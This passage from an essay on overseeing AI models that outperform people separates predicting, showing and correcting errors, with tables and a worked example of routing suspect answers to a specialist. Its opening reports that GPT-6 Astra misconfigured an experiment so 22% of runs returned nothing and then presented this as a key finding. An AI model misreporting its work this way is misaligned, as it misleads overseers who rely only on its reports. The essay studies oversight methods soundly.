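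Some of these failures are easy to see. When Epoch asked for a chart in its house style in October, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, and anyone could compare it with the examples. GPT-6 Astra's failure in an experiment was much harder to see. While testing other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A researcher who opened the runs could discover the mistake, but someone who read only the report would probably believe the finding.

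Mollick's account of Claude Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), fits this. Mollick thinks the model's remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. If so, it will also be harder to teach overseers to anticipate them.

*Humanity's First Exam* and Epoch's tests both use human performance as the standard. Epoch's staff can grade the models because they do the same work well themselves. These tests identify tasks that people still do better than strong models, so they can't show how overseers would cope with tasks that the model does better.

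### Three separate abilities

An overseer may be able to predict that an output is suspect, show that it is wrong, or supply the right answer, but having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. For example, if a model gives 79 × 103 as the factorization of 8,051, anyone can multiply the two numbers, get 8,137 and reject the answer without knowing that the correct factors are 83 and 97.

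| Case | Predict that it is suspect | Show that it is wrong | Supply the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo ignores a ring in danger | Yes, from the shape | Yes, by counting the ring's empty points and playing the moves out | Yes, for a competent player |
| A model miscounts mugs in a photograph | Only roughly | Yes, by counting | Yes |
| A model misjudges a distance in a photograph | Only roughly | Only with a measurement | Often not |
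| A model misreads its own failed experiment | Yes, if the overseer knows this weakness | Yes, from the records of the runs | Only by running the experiment again |

Overseers lose the third ability first, because when a model outperforms them on a kind of task, their own answers are on average worse than the model's. There can be exceptions within the task. In Go, for example, a competent amateur handles rings better than KataGo did, though nearly everything else worse. An overseer who knows of such an exception can still correct the model there.

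The second ability lasts wherever checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. Overseers can use a test to reject a program they could not have written, and they can expose an invented court case by looking up the citation. Many outputs have no such check. A medical prognosis or a business strategy may look equally sound whether it is right or wrong, and overseers find out which only after the decision has been made.

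The first can survive when the other two are gone, because it requires a record of past successes and failures but no skill at the task. Someone who has never played Go could learn that KataGo loses rings. But compiling that record requires a way to tell successes from failures. In Go, the rules determine who won. For a model that outperforms every available expert, the record would have to come from mechanical checks, cases with known answers, or later outcomes, which may take years.

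### What to do with a suspicion alone

The exam-question experiments showed that people can predict failures well and still not improve the final answers, so the result also depends heavily on what they do after predicting a failure.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 95% right. The overseer recognises a group of 100 questions on which the model gets only 80 right, but can't tell which 80. If the overseer answered these 100 questions alone, they would get 60 right. A specialist, who gets 95% right on any kind of question, would get 95.

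| What happens to the 100 suspect answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer accepts them | 80 | 20 |
| The overseer replaces them | 60 | 40 |
| A specialist replaces them | 95 | 5 |
| The organisation acts on none of them | 0 | 0 |

Passing the group to the specialist yields 15 more right answers. Passing 100 randomly chosen answers would yield no more on average, because the model would already have got 95 of them right. The overseer's knowledge of where the model is weak is useful here even though the overseer is worse than the model at the task.

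If no better specialist exists, the overseer can still withhold the answers. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good (80 ÷ 20 = 4), the same ratio as in the Marvin game. It makes sense for an irreversible step, such as deleting records, but not for a draft that somebody will revise anyway.

An overseer can also ask the same question in several ways. If a model counts four mugs on one try and five on the next, the overseer can tell, without seeing the picture, that at least one answer is wrong. This catches the kind of inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues measured, but not an error the model makes every time. KataGo still lost most of its games even when it searched ten million steps per move.

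A second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models often fail for the same reason. Asking the model to assess its own work may be even worse. Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work.

The overseer can also require an answer in a form that is easier to check. If every experiment report had been required to state how many runs returned no answer, readers would have seen the 22%. Even a reader who could not have designed the experiment could then have asked why so many runs were empty.
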